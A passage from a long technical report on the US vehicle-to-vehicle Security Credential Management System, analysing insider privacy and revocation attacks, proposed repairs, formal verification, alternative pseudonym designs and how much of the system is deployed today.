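A dishonest RA could get around this by attaching the same encrypted half from LA2 to two of the car's requests. LA1 can cancel out the repeated half, so the RA and LA1 could recognize that pair of certificates on the road. The PCA can prevent this by rejecting repeated half-values, because honest ones almost never repeat within a week. Without that check, the RA and LA1 should be separate organizations too.

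The list includes the MA's pairs because an MA that also ran another office could bypass that office's limits on the MA's requests. It includes the proxy because the proxy and the RA, if combined, could record where a known device was each time it connected.

### A compromised misbehavior authority

The MA could also abuse its position on its own. In a 2017 conference paper, *Protecting Vehicular Networks Privacy in the Presence of a Single Adversarial Authority*, Chen, Chang and colleagues argued that the SCMS fails to meet its own privacy goal in this case. Nobody supervised the MA's requests for linkage information, and the MA alone decided which cars to revoke.

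They assumed that the MA revokes a car once enough different cars have accused it. To count accusers, the MA must know which pseudonyms belong to the same car. In their model, the MA sends an LA a graph of which pseudonyms accused which, and the LA returns a graph of which cars accused which.

A curious MA that follows this procedure also learns about honest cars. In one example, seven pseudonyms belong to six cars, and only one car has the two accusers needed for revocation. The LA's answer identifies all six by their linkage seeds. With seeds from both LAs, the MA could recognize those cars' later certificates.

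The paper doesn't measure how many drivers this would affect, but its simulation allows an estimate. Over three weeks, 14,337 simulated cars generated 248 accusations involving at most 496 cars, so a curious MA could learn the seeds of no more than 3.5 percent of the fleet.

The later design by Brecht and colleagues leaks less. During an investigation, the LA can tell the MA only whether two half-values belong to the same car, and the MA gets no seeds. But by asking about one pair at a time, the MA can still reconstruct the same graph and link the certificates of honest drivers who filed several reports.

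An active MA can obtain a car's seed even when few reports accuse that car, by inventing the missing accusations. Suppose that the LA releases a seed only after three cars have accused the same car, and that Alice has accused Bob. The MA adds false accusations from David and Flora, and the LA releases Bob's seed. The MA wouldn't have to forge signatures, because the LA sees the graph and not the signed reports. The MA can repeat this for any car whose certificate it has seen, and Chen and colleagues note that a few extra revocations would hardly affect the system.

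In the procedure that Brecht and colleagues describe, the MA must sign its requests but does not have to show the other offices any evidence, so it doesn't need to invent accusations. An attack using invented accusations matters more in a stricter system where the LA checks the number of accusers.

### The proposed repair and its cost

Chen and colleagues first propose that the LA replace the seeds in its answer with random labels and shuffle the order of the cars. The MA can still count the accusations against each car. If the car labeled 2 has too many, the MA asks for that car's seed, and the LA can check the request against the graph.

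Even with random labels, an MA could link a car's certificates by adding accusations. It could accuse one of Bob's certificates five times under different names and look for the car whose count rose by five. If it did the same with another certificate and the same car's count rose again, it would know that both certificates belong to that car.

The LA would therefore do the counting itself and return only a table of random labels and accusation counts, with random noise added to each count. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect an answer. For a privacy parameter ε, adding or removing one accusation can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which changes each count by an average of 1/ε accusations, up or down.

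Chen and colleagues tested this on their simulated traffic, in which 5 percent of cars were malicious. They set the threshold for revocation at ten accusations:

| ε | Largest effect of one accusation on the likelihood of an answer | Average size of the noise | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 10 accusations | 32.66% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 times | 5 accusations | 14.11% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 3.3 accusations | 4.03% |
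| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 2 accusations | 1.61% |
| 0.8 | 2.23 times | 1.25 accusations | 0.40% |
| 1.0 | 2.72 times | 1 accusation | 0.00% |

They report a true-positive rate of 100 percent at every setting, which they define as the share of revoked certificates that the system revoked correctly. By that definition, the rate can't be 100 percent when some revocations were wrong, so they probably mean the share of guilty cars that the system caught. Few cars can have reached the threshold in any case, because with only 248 accusations, at most 24 cars could have had ten each.

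Each false-positive rate is also based on only 248 cases, and the rate doesn't fall steadily as the noise shrinks. It was 0.81 percent at an ε of 0.6 but 2.02 percent at 0.7. The test shows that strong privacy causes many wrongful revocations, but not whether the rate at an ε of 1.0 is low enough for 250 million cars.

Privacy also declines with each answer, because the values of ε add up. Weekly queries at 0.5 would total 78 over three years, and a limit of e^78 is too large to guarantee any privacy. Chen and colleagues reply that certificates expire, the data change and only the MA makes queries, so privacy should decline more slowly than in this worst case.

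Noise protects less against an MA that invents many accusations. If the MA added 30 against Bob, one count in the table would rise by about 30, far more than the noise at an ε of 0.5. The MA could then request the seed for that row. The LA also discards accusations from cars that accuse unusually often, but the MA could attribute the 30 accusations to 30 different cars. The repair limits what the MA learns from the table, but it doesn't seem to stop the MA from framing a car to get its seed.

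Requiring signed reports as evidence would make it harder to invent accusations. The LA is a poor choice to check the reports, because they contain certificates and positions, and the LA could link the certificates. The PCA may be a better choice because it already knows the certificates and can't tell which ones belong to the same car, although it would learn where some of them were used.

Another patent application from OnBoard Security, by Kumar, Whyte and Jain, describes a system that produces encrypted records connecting each linkage value to its seed. The MA could then get seeds only for the linkage values under suspicion. That would protect honest cars from a curious MA, but the MA could still target a car by inventing a suspicion.

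### Framing a car

A compromised MA could frame a car by following the normal revocation procedure without a good reason. The PCA, the RA and the LAs would see properly signed requests. As safeguards, Brecht and colleagues recommend limits on requests and audited logs, but the auditors would need to see the misbehavior reports to tell a wrongful revocation from a justified one.

*Blackchain* (2017) proposes replacing the single MA with several authorities. Groups of vehicles would agree on who had misbehaved, roadside units would combine their conclusions, and the authorities would record each revocation on a shared blockchain. A dishonest authority could not then revoke a car in secret. But the record would not prove that the car had misbehaved, so the correctness of a revocation would still depend on the vehicles and their sensors.

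The PCA could frame a car too. Boldyreva and colleagues note that a corrupt certificate authority can issue a certificate for any key and so frame any user, although it can't forge signatures under the user's real keys. In the SCMS, the PCA could copy the linkage value from a car's certificate into a new certificate for a key of its own, then sign false messages with that key. When the MA investigated, the PCA's records would lead to the innocent car. The car would have no obvious way to prove that a second certificate existed unless someone compared the public keys in the two certificates.

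Drivers could also frame each other. Chen and colleagues simulated 71 attackers who accused innocent cars, sometimes in groups, and tested whether the LA could identify them by how often they accused others. The LA caught all the attackers who accused 1 in 100 of the cars they met. When they worked alone and accused 1 in 10,000, it caught only 4 of the 71. The false-positive rate never exceeded 0.38 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who rarely accuses anyone can harm only a few cars, and that the LA may still catch it later.

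### Disabling revocation

Insiders could also protect a misbehaving car from revocation. The revocation list works only if both LAs derived their half-values from the seeds they later release and the RA attached the right halves to the right car. No office checks either condition when the system issues certificates. The PCA sees individual half-values, so it can't tell whether they came from one chain.

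| Insider | What it could do | Result after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| One LA | Use several seeds for one car and release only one | Certificates made from the other seeds still work |
| One LA | Supply random half-values that come from no seed | The published entry matches none of the car's certificates |
| RA | Combine one car's half-values from LA1 with another car's from LA2 | The published entry matches none of the car's certificates |
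| RA | Order certificates from a new chain for a revoked car | The old entry doesn't match the new certificates |

One dishonest LA can corrupt a linkage value, because one wrong half makes the value wrong. But the LA doesn't know which car it is serving, so without help it would have to corrupt values at random. The RA knows which device each order is for and could use that knowledge to sell this protection to a particular driver.

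The RA can also easily explain why a car has more than one chain, because Brecht and colleagues allow several chains per device as an exception. When the MA revokes a car, the RA is supposed to return a label for each of its chains. A dishonest RA could leave one out, or return another car's labels so that the MA revokes an innocent driver's car instead.

The MA can detect some of this before it publishes an entry. If the reported certificate is from the current week, the MA can compute the week's linkage values from the two seeds and check that the reported value is among them. If the certificate is older, the MA can't do this check because the seeds can't be used to compute values for earlier weeks. The MA could then ask each LA to confirm that the label and the certificate's half-value belong to the same chain, but the steps Brecht and colleagues describe don't include this.

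Testing could find widespread sabotage earlier. The SCMS Manager could enroll test cars that look ordinary to the offices, obtain their seeds and compare the linkage values computed from those seeds with the values in the cars' certificates. If an LA had tampered with 1 chain in 100, a test of 300 cars would find at least one bad chain about 95 percent of the time. Testing would probably miss an RA that protected only a few paying customers.

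If an LA's seeds are useless, the MA could list the car's certificates one by one, as it does for certificates without linkage values. The entries would be much longer, but this is manageable for a few cars. It doesn't help if the RA is dishonest, because the RA could withhold the request hashes that the PCA needs to find the certificates.

New certificates issued to a revoked car are the hardest to detect. The MA never learns the car's enrollment certificate, so if another car reports the revoked car again, the MA can't tell that it has already revoked that car. To catch this, someone would have to audit the RA's orders against its blacklist.

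OnBoard Security's patent would remove the LAs and have the RA and the PCA compute linkage values together under encryption. No LA could then supply bad halves, but the RA would still decide which vehicle identifier to enter and whom to serve.

### What formal verification has established

Barbera built a formal model of the SCMS for a 2025 master's thesis in Turin and tested it with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within the model. The modeled attacker can read, block, alter and create messages but can't break the encryption or guess a secret.

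| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The car's long-term key and key seeds stay secret | Proved |
| Five of six types of message come from the claimed sender | Proved |
| Requests from the RA to the PCA come from the RA | Failed; an attacker can forge them |
| Messages stay authentic after an attacker steals the PCA's or an LA's key | Failed; Tamarin found attacks |
| Messages stay authentic when an attacker controls an enrolled car | Proved |
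| Pseudonymity | No result; Tamarin ran out of memory |

The five proved message types are the car's requests, the PCA's replies, the half-values from each of the two LAs, and the safety messages. The forged RA requests are less alarming than they look, because the model has the RA send unsigned messages over a public channel, whereas Brecht and colleagues require the offices to communicate over protected connections. The result shows that the system depends on those connections. If an implementer left them out, anyone with the PCA's public key could send it requests.

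Attacks with a stolen LA key are closer to the sabotage described above, because the attacker can send half-values that the PCA accepts as genuine. An attacker who controls a car with a valid enrollment certificate can request pseudonym certificates like any other driver, which is why the system needs revocation.

There is no result for the most important privacy property. Even a successful proof would have covered only part of it, because Barbera tested whether an attacker could tell which of two keys had signed a certificate request, not whether two offices could track a car by pooling their records.

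Barbera also simplified the parts most relevant to insiders. The LAs supply fresh random numbers instead of values derived from a seed, so the model can't show whether a published seed revokes the right car. The model leaves out the proxy, and its revocation steps end at the RA and don't include the LAs or the public list. It represents exclusive-or as a function with no algebraic rules, so Tamarin could not find an attack that cancels out one half-value.

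The proofs by Boldyreva and colleagues cover some of what is missing. They allow for a dishonest RA or PCA and directly test whether certificate keys can be linked, but they deal only with the butterfly keys. Neither study verifies the whole path from a misbehavior report to a revoked car. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017), an earlier study that used Tamarin, found two flaws in a different vehicle revocation scheme, so a similar analysis of the SCMS would be worth doing.

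### What separation does not cover

Some ways of tracking a car need no help from the offices, and Brecht and colleagues exclude two of them from the design. One is radio fingerprinting, which recognizes a transmitter by quirks in its signal. A car keeps the same transmitter when it changes certificates, so the signal can link the old certificate to the new one.

The other is a dense network of receivers that records every message. If each receiver picks up messages within 300 meters, about 170 could cover 100 kilometers of road. Whoever ran the network could follow cars even as their certificates changed, and would also have the recordings that dishonest insiders need. Brecht and colleagues suggest that countering such attacks will take other technical measures and possibly laws.

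Organizational separation works by keeping organizations from sharing information, so it also offers little protection against a government that can compel several of them to hand over their records. Court orders to the PCA and the RA would be enough to link a recorded message to an enrolled device, and further orders for installation and registration records could identify the owner.

The same two offices could also work in the other direction, starting from a known device. The RA could provide the hashes of all the device's requests, and the PCA could find the matching certificates. Investigators could then search recorded messages for those certificates.

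The one-way chain of seeds prevents the public from computing a car's earlier linkage values, but it doesn't protect the car's past from such orders, because each LA stores the initial seed and can compute every value since the first week. Deleting that seed from the LA's database would not be enough, because the RA's label for the chain is the same seed in encrypted form, and the LA can decrypt it. To limit how far back an order could reach, the LAs would have to regularly replace the labels with ones based on later seeds, and everyone would have to delete the old labels and certificate records.

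## What other ways are there to divide the power to trace a car?

In the SCMS, two cooperating offices can link a car's certificates, and once the MA has revoked a car, anyone with the public list can link its messages too. Other designers have given this power to different parties. Their designs differ in who can link certificates, who can identify the car, how the system stops a misbehaving car, and what the drawbacks are.

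### Europe refuses new certificates

The European system uses two offices. The enrollment authority (EA) knows the car's identity and gives it a long-term credential. The authorization authority (AA) issues its pseudonym certificates, which the European rules call authorization tickets. The car sends its request to the AA and includes its identity in a form that only the EA can read. The AA forwards the unreadable identity to the EA, the EA confirms that the car may have tickets, and the AA issues them without learning which car they are for.

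This resembles the split between the RA and the PCA in the US design, but without the shuffling or the linkage authorities. If a car asks for several tickets at once, the AA knows they belong to the same car. Identifying the car requires both authorities. In *IFAL*, Verheul, Hicks and Garcia describe the system as relying on another authority that can compel these two to link a ticket to the car's registered owner.

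European cars receive revocation lists for the authorities' certificates but not for tickets. The European Commission stated in its 2019 rules that authorities do not revoke tickets, which therefore need short lifetimes. A ticket is valid for at most a week, and a car may hold at most three months' supply. To remove a car, the EA puts the car's long-term credential on an unpublished internal blacklist and refuses later requests.

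The current certificate policy is Release 3.0, from 2024, according to *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, a guide from CEDR, the association of European road authorities. The European certificate format also suggests that the system refuses tickets rather than revoking them. US certificates include their revocation authority and series, but ETSI's certificate format standard sets both fields to zero, so a receiver would not know which revocation list to check. *EU CCMS Security Policy*, an undated summary from the international standards committee ISO/TC 204, mentions revoking tickets but doesn't explain how, so the format is better evidence.

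A blacklisted car can keep sending until its tickets run out. An attacker who collects new tickets at every opportunity would always have nearly three months of tickets left. The rules also allow up to 100 tickets to be valid at once, five times the US minimum, so one tampered unit could pose as 100 cars.

CEDR estimates that a national certificate system costs €500,000 to €1 million to set up and €200,000 to €400,000 a year to run. It calls these figures highly uncertain and had only two real examples to base them on, one of which was a four-year contract for German motorways worth about €825,000.

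### V-tokens: the identity travels inside the certificate

*V-tokens for Conditional Pseudonymity in VANETs* (Schaub, Kargl and colleagues, 2010) describes a design meant to avoid any record that connects cars to certificates. (VANETs are networks of vehicles that communicate directly.) Each certificate contains the car's identity in encrypted form, called a V-token. Opening it takes several authorities, because each has only a share of the decryption key. In the paper's example, a judge, a data protection agency and the police apply their shares in that order, so only the police learn which car it was.

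The difficulty is to make sure that the token contains the right identity without letting the issuer recognize it later. The procedure has four steps:

1. The car identifies itself to its home authority, which confirms the identity it must encrypt.
2. The car makes a batch of tokens, each with a new random number, and disguises them so that the authority can sign them without reading them.
3. The authority picks at least half of the batch at random and makes the car reveal their contents. If these are all correct, it signs the rest.
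4. The car removes the disguise, which leaves the signatures valid. It sends each token over an anonymous connection to a pseudonym provider, which puts the token in a certificate.

The home authority never sees the tokens it signs, and the provider never learns who sent them. Even if the two pool their records, they can't link a certificate to a car, as long as the connection is anonymous and many cars' tokens have the same expiry date. In the SCMS, the RA and the PCA can easily make that link by pooling their records.

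Step 3 is weaker than Schaub and colleagues suggest. They write that the unopened tokens are correct except with exponentially small probability, but this holds only for a car that falsifies many tokens. If the authority opens half the batch, a car that falsifies one token has a 50 percent chance of getting it signed. Opening 99 of every 100 tokens would cut the chance to 1 percent, but the car would then have to make 100 tokens for each certificate, or 104,000 a year for 1,040 certificates. The authority knows which car it is dealing with, so the risk of getting caught may deter some drivers.

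With V-tokens, investigators also can't link certificates without identifying the drivers. To find out whether 12 suspicious certificates came from one car, they have to open all 12, and if the certificates belong to 12 honest drivers, the police learn all 12 identities. In the SCMS, the MA would learn only that the cars were different.

Once the authorities open a token, the home authority can refuse the car new tokens. The car keeps the certificates it already has, and Schaub and colleagues left revoking those for future work. Opening one certificate doesn't reveal the others, which protects the driver's privacy but also means nobody can list them.

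Another weakness is that cars broadcast their sealed identities to anyone with a receiver. An SCMS office can delete its own records, but not other people's recordings of old certificates. If enough key shares leaked years later, or a quantum computer broke the encryption, every recorded certificate could be traced to its car.

The token also takes up at least 61 bytes, according to Bißmeyer, Petit and Bayarou's *CoPRA*. That would make the 117-byte certificate that NHTSA expected about 50% larger. Obtaining tokens takes several rounds of messages, which is a drawback for cars that are online for only a few seconds.

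### CoPRA: answers only for approved requests

Bißmeyer and colleagues keep the records and control who can use them. They assume two authorities like the European EA and AA. For each certificate, the AA creates a resolution number, files it with the certificate and sends it to the EA, which files it with the car. An investigator who wants to trace a certificate proceeds as follows:

1. The investigator sends the evidence, including messages signed by the suspect, to a data protection agency, which signs its approval.
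2. The investigator shows the evidence and the approval to the AA. If the AA accepts them, it returns the resolution number, encrypted so that only the EA can read it.
3. The investigator passes this to the EA, which checks the signatures and permissions and looks up the car.

Another way is to give different requesters different information. The police can get the car's long-term identity, while a misbehavior authority gets a temporary label. The label is a hash of the car's identity, a random value and an expiry date, and the authority can use it to recognize other certificates of the same car. For 12 certificates, the authority would compare 12 labels instead of asking between 11 and 66 questions. The data protection agency's approval is optional for such requests.

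CoPRA would make it harder to frame a car than the SCMS procedure, which doesn't require the MA to show evidence. However, the AA sees where and when the suspects sent the messages. The two authorities could still get around the checks by working together, which would let them link and name every car. An investigator and a corrupt data protection agency could also get around the checks with help from either the AA or a driver willing to report a fake event.

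The published protocol also seems to give the EA more power than its designers intended. When a car requests a certificate, the AA sends the EA a hash of the request, which consists of the new public key and the car's encrypted identity. The EA also gets the encrypted identity itself. If the EA later overhears a certificate, it can hash the certificate's public key with each encrypted identity it has stored until the result matches a hash from the AA, which identifies the car without anyone's help. ETSI's protocol avoids this because the car mixes into the hash a secret that the EA never gets.

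CoPRA adds nothing to the certificates and needs at least 8 bytes per certificate in the authorities' databases. Bißmeyer and colleagues estimated that their test system could answer about 250 requests a minute, or 360,000 a day. Tracing all 9 million false alarms a day estimated earlier for the US fleet would take 25 such systems, which is affordable, but it would mean tracing millions of honest cars. CoPRA doesn't include a way to remove a car, so the EA would have to refuse it new certificates, as in Europe.

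### Activation codes

The European rules limit how many certificates a car can carry because the authorities can't take them back. With activation codes, a car can carry a large supply of certificates but needs a short code to use each period's batch. Verheul and colleagues call their version IFAL, for "issue first, activate later".

In IFAL, the car gets certificates for its whole life at the start. Its secure chip holds one private key, and the AA multiplies the matching public key by a different secret number for each certificate. An activation code lets the car compute those numbers for one period, and the car needs both the code and the chip to sign. The AA generates the codes and the EA delivers them.

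A code has 28 characters, short enough to send in a text message or for a mechanic to type in during a service. Without codes, a day's supply of five-minute certificates would take up about 37 kilobytes, which Verheul and colleagues count as 308 text messages. But a 15-year supply of five-minute certificates would need about 200 megabytes of storage in the car, and the SCMS designers had thought 37 megabytes too expensive. The advantage is that a car has only one valid certificate at a time, apart from short overlaps, so a tampered unit can't pose as 20 cars.

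To exclude a car, the AA stops issuing its codes, and the car can no longer sign messages once the current period ends. This doesn't require publishing anything that would let strangers recognize the car. The AA still has to identify which car to exclude, and IFAL makes this very easy. Each time the AA signs a certificate, it needs a number that looks random, which it produces by encrypting a counter and the car's internal reference number. It can therefore recover the reference number from any certificate it has signed, without a database.

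The AA can thus link all of a car's certificates on its own, which no single office in the SCMS is supposed to be able to do. Identifying the car also requires the EA, but Verheul and colleagues expect the national vehicle registration agency to fill that role. In the SCMS, investigators would still need other records to get from the device to its owner.

IEEE 1609.2.1 includes a related mechanism, activation codes for pseudonym certificates (ACPC). It keeps the SCMS offices and adds one that manages the codes. That office assigns each car to an endpoint of a branching tree and picks a secret for the top of the tree. Hashing a secret gives the secrets of the two branches below it, down to the individual cars. If the office publishes the secret at the top, every car can compute its code. To exclude car 3 out of eight, the office instead publishes one secret that covers cars 1 and 2, one for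 car 4, and one that covers cars 5 to 8, and car 3 can't compute its code from these.

Every car gets the same broadcast, so none has to identify itself to obtain its code. With 10,000 excluded cars out of 300 million, the office might have to publish about 150,000 secrets per period. At 16 bytes each, they would take up 2.4 megabytes, six times the size of the equivalent revocation list, although each car needs only one secret. Activation codes make public linking unnecessary, but the MA still needs the PCA and the RA to find out which car to exclude.

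### Removing the linkage authorities

Simplicio and colleagues propose an SCMS without linkage authorities, which they expect to cut costs and eliminate a potential point of failure or collusion. The remaining offices would then have to produce the linkage values. If the RA did this alone, it could recognize its customers' certificates on the road, and if the PCA did, it would know which certificates belonged to the same car. The two therefore have to compute each value jointly, with neither seeing the whole calculation, as in the OnBoard Security patent described earlier.

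This wouldn't create a new dangerous pair, because the RA and the PCA can already link everything by comparing request hashes. It would remove three pairs that can link certificates today, the PCA with either LA and the two LAs together. However, fewer offices could refuse an improper request. A corrupt MA could get a car onto the public list with answers from only the PCA and the RA, whereas today it also needs answers from both LAs.

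### Cars that remove themselves

In a few designs, nobody needs to trace the car. In REWIRE, which Verheul and colleagues review, the authority sends an order addressed to a pseudonym, and a trusted chip in the car that used that pseudonym shuts off the car's credentials. The authority never learns which car it was. This protects drivers even if all the certificate authorities collude. A related proposal has cars generate their own pseudonyms, which removes the pseudonym authority.

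These schemes rely on the suspect to carry out the order. They assume that nobody can break into the chip and that the car's computer will pass the order on. An owner who has tampered with the computer could block the order, so these schemes are better suited to faulty cars than to attackers.

### Revocation lists or refused renewal?

| Design | Who can link certificates | Who can name the car | How it stops a car | Main cost |
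|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCMS | RA and PCA, PCA and an LA, or both LAs; anyone after revocation | RA and PCA find the device; naming takes outside records | Public list and refused renewal | Two linkage authorities; receivers must store the list |
| European system | AA, for tickets requested together; otherwise both authorities | EA and AA together | Refused renewal, within three months | Cars must connect at least every three months |
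| V-tokens | The authorities with key shares, by naming the car | The same authorities | Refused renewal | At least 61 bytes per certificate |
| CoPRA | MA, with the help of AA and EA | Police, with approval and the help of AA and EA | Refused renewal | Server time and stored records |
| IFAL | AA alone | EA and AA together | Withheld code, within one period | Storage in the car; regular codes |
| SCMS with activation codes | As in the SCMS, but without a public list | As in the SCMS | Withheld code, within one period | A broadcast every period; another office |

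The SCMS needs a public list because its designers expected many cars to connect rarely and gave them up to three years' supply of certificates. If the system only refused renewal, a car that had just received a full supply could send false messages for three years.

The list also has delays, about 16 days plus the investigation if cars connect once a week. Refusing to renew a car's certificates would be about as fast if cars carried only a two-week supply. That would be enough for cars that connected weekly, but a car that spent the winter in a garage without a connection would have no valid certificates in spring, and other cars would get no warnings from it until it connected.

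Refusal also does less harm when the accusation is wrong. An honest car on the public list has to stop transmitting to avoid being tracked, and then go through bootstrapping again. Refusing it new certificates or withholding its codes would not let strangers track it, and the system could reverse the decision once someone fixed the fault or found the mistake.

Verheul and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by keeping a small revocation list alongside activation codes, for cars and roadside units with good connections. A shorter certificate supply would also free up space on the list sooner, because an entry can be removed once the car's certificates have expired. With three months' supply instead of three years', a list of 10,000 entries would have room for about 770 revocations a week instead of 64.

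## How much of the design is in operation today?

Companies issue SCMS certificates for real deployments, and at least one company has tested a misbehavior authority (MA) with working radios. But no known public record shows that separate organizations run the two linkage authorities (LAs), or that an MA has ever used linkage seeds to revoke a car in ordinary service. Separating the LAs protects drivers from insiders, and linkage seeds let one short entry revoke a car.

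### The federal rule that never took effect

After the Ann Arbor trial, NHTSA began work on a rule. *National Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Deployment Support* (Kolleda, Poling and colleagues, 2018), a report that consultants wrote for USDOT, describes the steps. In August 2014 the agency published an assessment of V2V's readiness, covering feasibility, privacy, security, costs and safety benefits, and asked for public comment on requiring the technology. In December 2016 it decided to propose requiring V2V radios in light vehicles from model year 2022 on.

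The rule proposed in the Federal Register on January 12, 2017 would have created a new safety standard, No. 150, and given the SCMS a guaranteed and growing set of users. With up to 17 million new vehicles a year, it would by now have put tens of millions of equipped vehicles on the road.

Kolleda and colleagues noted that by January 2018, signals from NHTSA already cast doubt on the proposed rule. They argued that the country needed a national SCMS anyway, because messages to and from roadside equipment need certificates too. NHTSA (2023) formally withdrew the proposal almost seven years after publishing it.

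One problem was the proposal's choice of radio, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission decided to shrink the band reserved for vehicle messages and move them to C-V2X, a radio based on cellular technology. The withdrawal notice cites a commission order and discusses doubts about whether V2V over DSRC would still be effective or viable.

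The certificates don't depend on the type of radio, so this didn't make the SCMS obsolete. But without a rule, no carmaker has to install V2V or buy certificates. The industry also had to work out for itself who would run and pay for the offices.

### The pilot system

CAMP built its working version of the SCMS with NHTSA's support while the rule was pending. CAMP's specification of November 2016 runs to more than 600 pages and includes procedures for reporting misbehavior and revoking cars, but the running software did less. CAMP planned three copies of the system, each with its own root authority:

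- an internal copy for development
- a test copy that device makers could reach over the internet, which could revoke certificates only by hand
- a production copy for approved devices at USDOT's pilot sites, which would open without an MA and so could not receive or handle misbehavior reports

The specification's guide for device developers left misbehavior reporting to a later release. CAMP also planned to add electors, automatic enrollment and enrollment certificate renewal to the test copy.

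The production copy opened in September 2017, when the pilot sites began full-scale deployment, according to USDOT's web page *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, archived in December 2020. Only federally funded research sites could enroll, and the system supported only selected applications. USDOT expected it to run through December 2020. It was meant to teach policymakers and industry what such a system involves, so that private companies could build the national one.

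USDOT chose New York City, Wyoming and Tampa as the three pilot sites in September 2015, according to its *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024). The pilots warned real drivers, and in Wyoming half of those who got an alert about a work zone or winter weather slowed down. The pilots also showed that equipment from different sites could exchange messages by radio.

USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2025) describes all three sites as using a "centralized, third-party" SCMS. The phrase may mean only that the sites relied on an outside system rather than each running their own. It doesn't establish whether separate organizations ran the offices inside that system.

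Misbehavior reporting reached the pilots after 2016. In a training course from about 2020, USDOT wrote that some certificate providers had built a misbehavior authority (MA) that could investigate the reports and revoke devices.

### Who issues certificates now?

Private companies were supplying certificates before the government's system reached the end of its planned life. INTEGRITY Security Services (2020), a US company, announced in January 2020 that its system served the federal pilots and other state and local programs. Two years later, the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a joint program of transportation agencies, listed five providers:

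| Provider | Country listed |
|---|---|
| AutoCrypt | South Korea |
| BlackBerry | Canada |
| ESCRYPT | Canada |
| INTEGRITY Security Services | United States |
| Microsec | Hungary |

The market is still active. In February 2026, AUTOCRYPT (2026) issued the first version of its practices statement for a V2X root authority, which describes how the authority works so that others can decide whether to trust it. In September 2025, INTEGRITY Security Services (2025) announced that it could also issue certificates in the European Union, and claimed a "commanding position" in North America.

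A list of providers doesn't show how many vehicles use their certificates. In September 2025, 5GAA described a new "Day One Deployment District" in Atlanta as the largest C-V2X deployment, but its announcement, *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"* (2025), doesn't give the number of equipped vehicles or roadside units. The announcement describes carmakers as moving from pilot projects toward production-ready designs, which suggests that most were not yet selling cars with C-V2X radios. The district is mainly a roadside project, built to a 5GAA guide for communication between vehicles and infrastructure.

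Counting connected cars as V2X vehicles would also greatly overstate the number in the SCMS. A 2025 5GAA report cites a Stellantis system as an example of V2X over mobile networks. The system sends cars alerts about emergency vehicles, and the announcement linked in the report gives the number of cars as 1.8 million. In services like this one, company servers authenticate each other with ordinary internet certificates, so the cars don't need SCMS pseudonym certificates to receive an alert.

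### Do separate organizations run the linkage authorities?

Two LAs protect drivers only if no single organization controls both. No known public document shows that any provider has separated control of its LAs, and the available evidence suggests that providers tend to run several of the authorities themselves. In its 2020 announcement, INTEGRITY Security Services described both the certificate system and the MA as its own services, although Brecht and colleagues had wanted a separate organization to run the MA.

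A single company could still keep its two LAs on different computers, with different staff and keys. That would help protect drivers from a hacker who broke into one server or a curious employee of one LA, but not from the company itself or a court that ordered it to hand over all its records.

Outsiders can't check whether separate organizations run the two linkage authorities (LAs). A linkage value looks the same whether two organizations, two servers or one program produced its halves, and the LA identifiers on the revocation list don't show who operates each LA. A deployer would have to ask the provider or rely on an auditor.

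Providers also face little commercial pressure to separate the LAs. Road agencies are among the main customers, and their roadside units don't need privacy or linkage values. The drivers who would benefit don't choose the provider. Paying another organization to run one of its LAs would give a provider a cost that its competitors could avoid, so providers probably won't do this unless a customer or a common policy requires it.

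### Has an MA ever revoked a car through its seeds?

The best evidence of a working MA is the test that INTEGRITY Security Services announced in January 2020. It took place at the Turner-Fairbank Highway Research Center, a federal research site, and several companies took part:

- Qualcomm supplied software that detected and reported misbehavior.
- Savari supplied the units for vehicles.
- Siemens supplied the roadside units.
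- Noblis coordinated the project.

Vehicle and roadside units detected misbehavior and sent reports to the MA. The MA then returned a revocation list that removed the misbehaving device.

The announcement doesn't specify whether the list used linkage seeds. A device whose certificates have no linkage values, such as a roadside unit, can be added to a revocation list without either LA taking part. It's also unclear how the MA decided that the reports were correct. The company offered its misbehavior criteria and report format on request, so at that time they were its own and not a common standard.

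The test also came only six months after Henry called misbehavior detection a critical part of the SCMS that remained "relatively undeveloped". The test showed that reports and lists could travel through the system but, like other staged tests, couldn't measure how often an MA would wrongly accuse honest cars.

No known public record describes an MA revoking a car in ordinary service through its seeds. Providers may have revoked cars this way without announcing it, or such revocations may be rare. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1 misbehaving car in 10,000 each year, a fleet the size of the Ann Arbor trial would produce about one case every three and a half years, so a small deployment could run properly for years without needing to revoke a car.

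The revocation lists are public, so checking them could settle much of this. Anyone with access to each provider's current list could count the entries that contain linkage seeds. Any seeds would show that the mechanism had been used on real certificates, although the list alone wouldn't show whether they belonged to a private car or a test unit. An empty list wouldn't prove that no revocation had ever happened, because entries can be removed once a car's certificates expire.

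### A policy without general agreement

Kolleda and colleagues warned in 2018 that without an agreed model for ownership and governance, the SCMS could become unsustainable, with varying levels of security. In July 2025, 5GAA found that the US and Canada still had no commonly accepted certificate policy, the set of rules that providers must meet before others trust their certificates. Some providers had written their own policies, which 5GAA considered incomplete.

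Without common rules, cars with valid certificates may not be able to use each other's messages. If two cars get their certificates from providers whose root authorities don't trust each other, each car will reject the other's warnings, even accurate ones. 5GAA concluded that commercial incentives alone had not led providers to adopt common rules.

The group published a draft policy, based largely on the European one, for comment. The draft generally permits one participant to combine roles, but it allows bans on particular combinations where there is a conflict of interest or a need to keep duties separate.

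One clause fits badly with the purpose of V2V. The draft does not authorize certificates for uses that "could lead directly to death, personal injury or severe environmental damage", and gives nuclear facilities, aircraft and weapons as examples. Read literally, the clause could also cover a car that brakes automatically in response to a false message. The SCMS designers had assumed that cars would only warn their drivers.

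By September 2025, 5GAA was calling the document its certificate policy and had scheduled an online session to introduce it, with speakers from BMW, Qualcomm and Microsec. Publishing the policy doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, and there is no known announcement that USDOT, a carmaker or the industry as a whole has adopted it since.

### Who governs the system?

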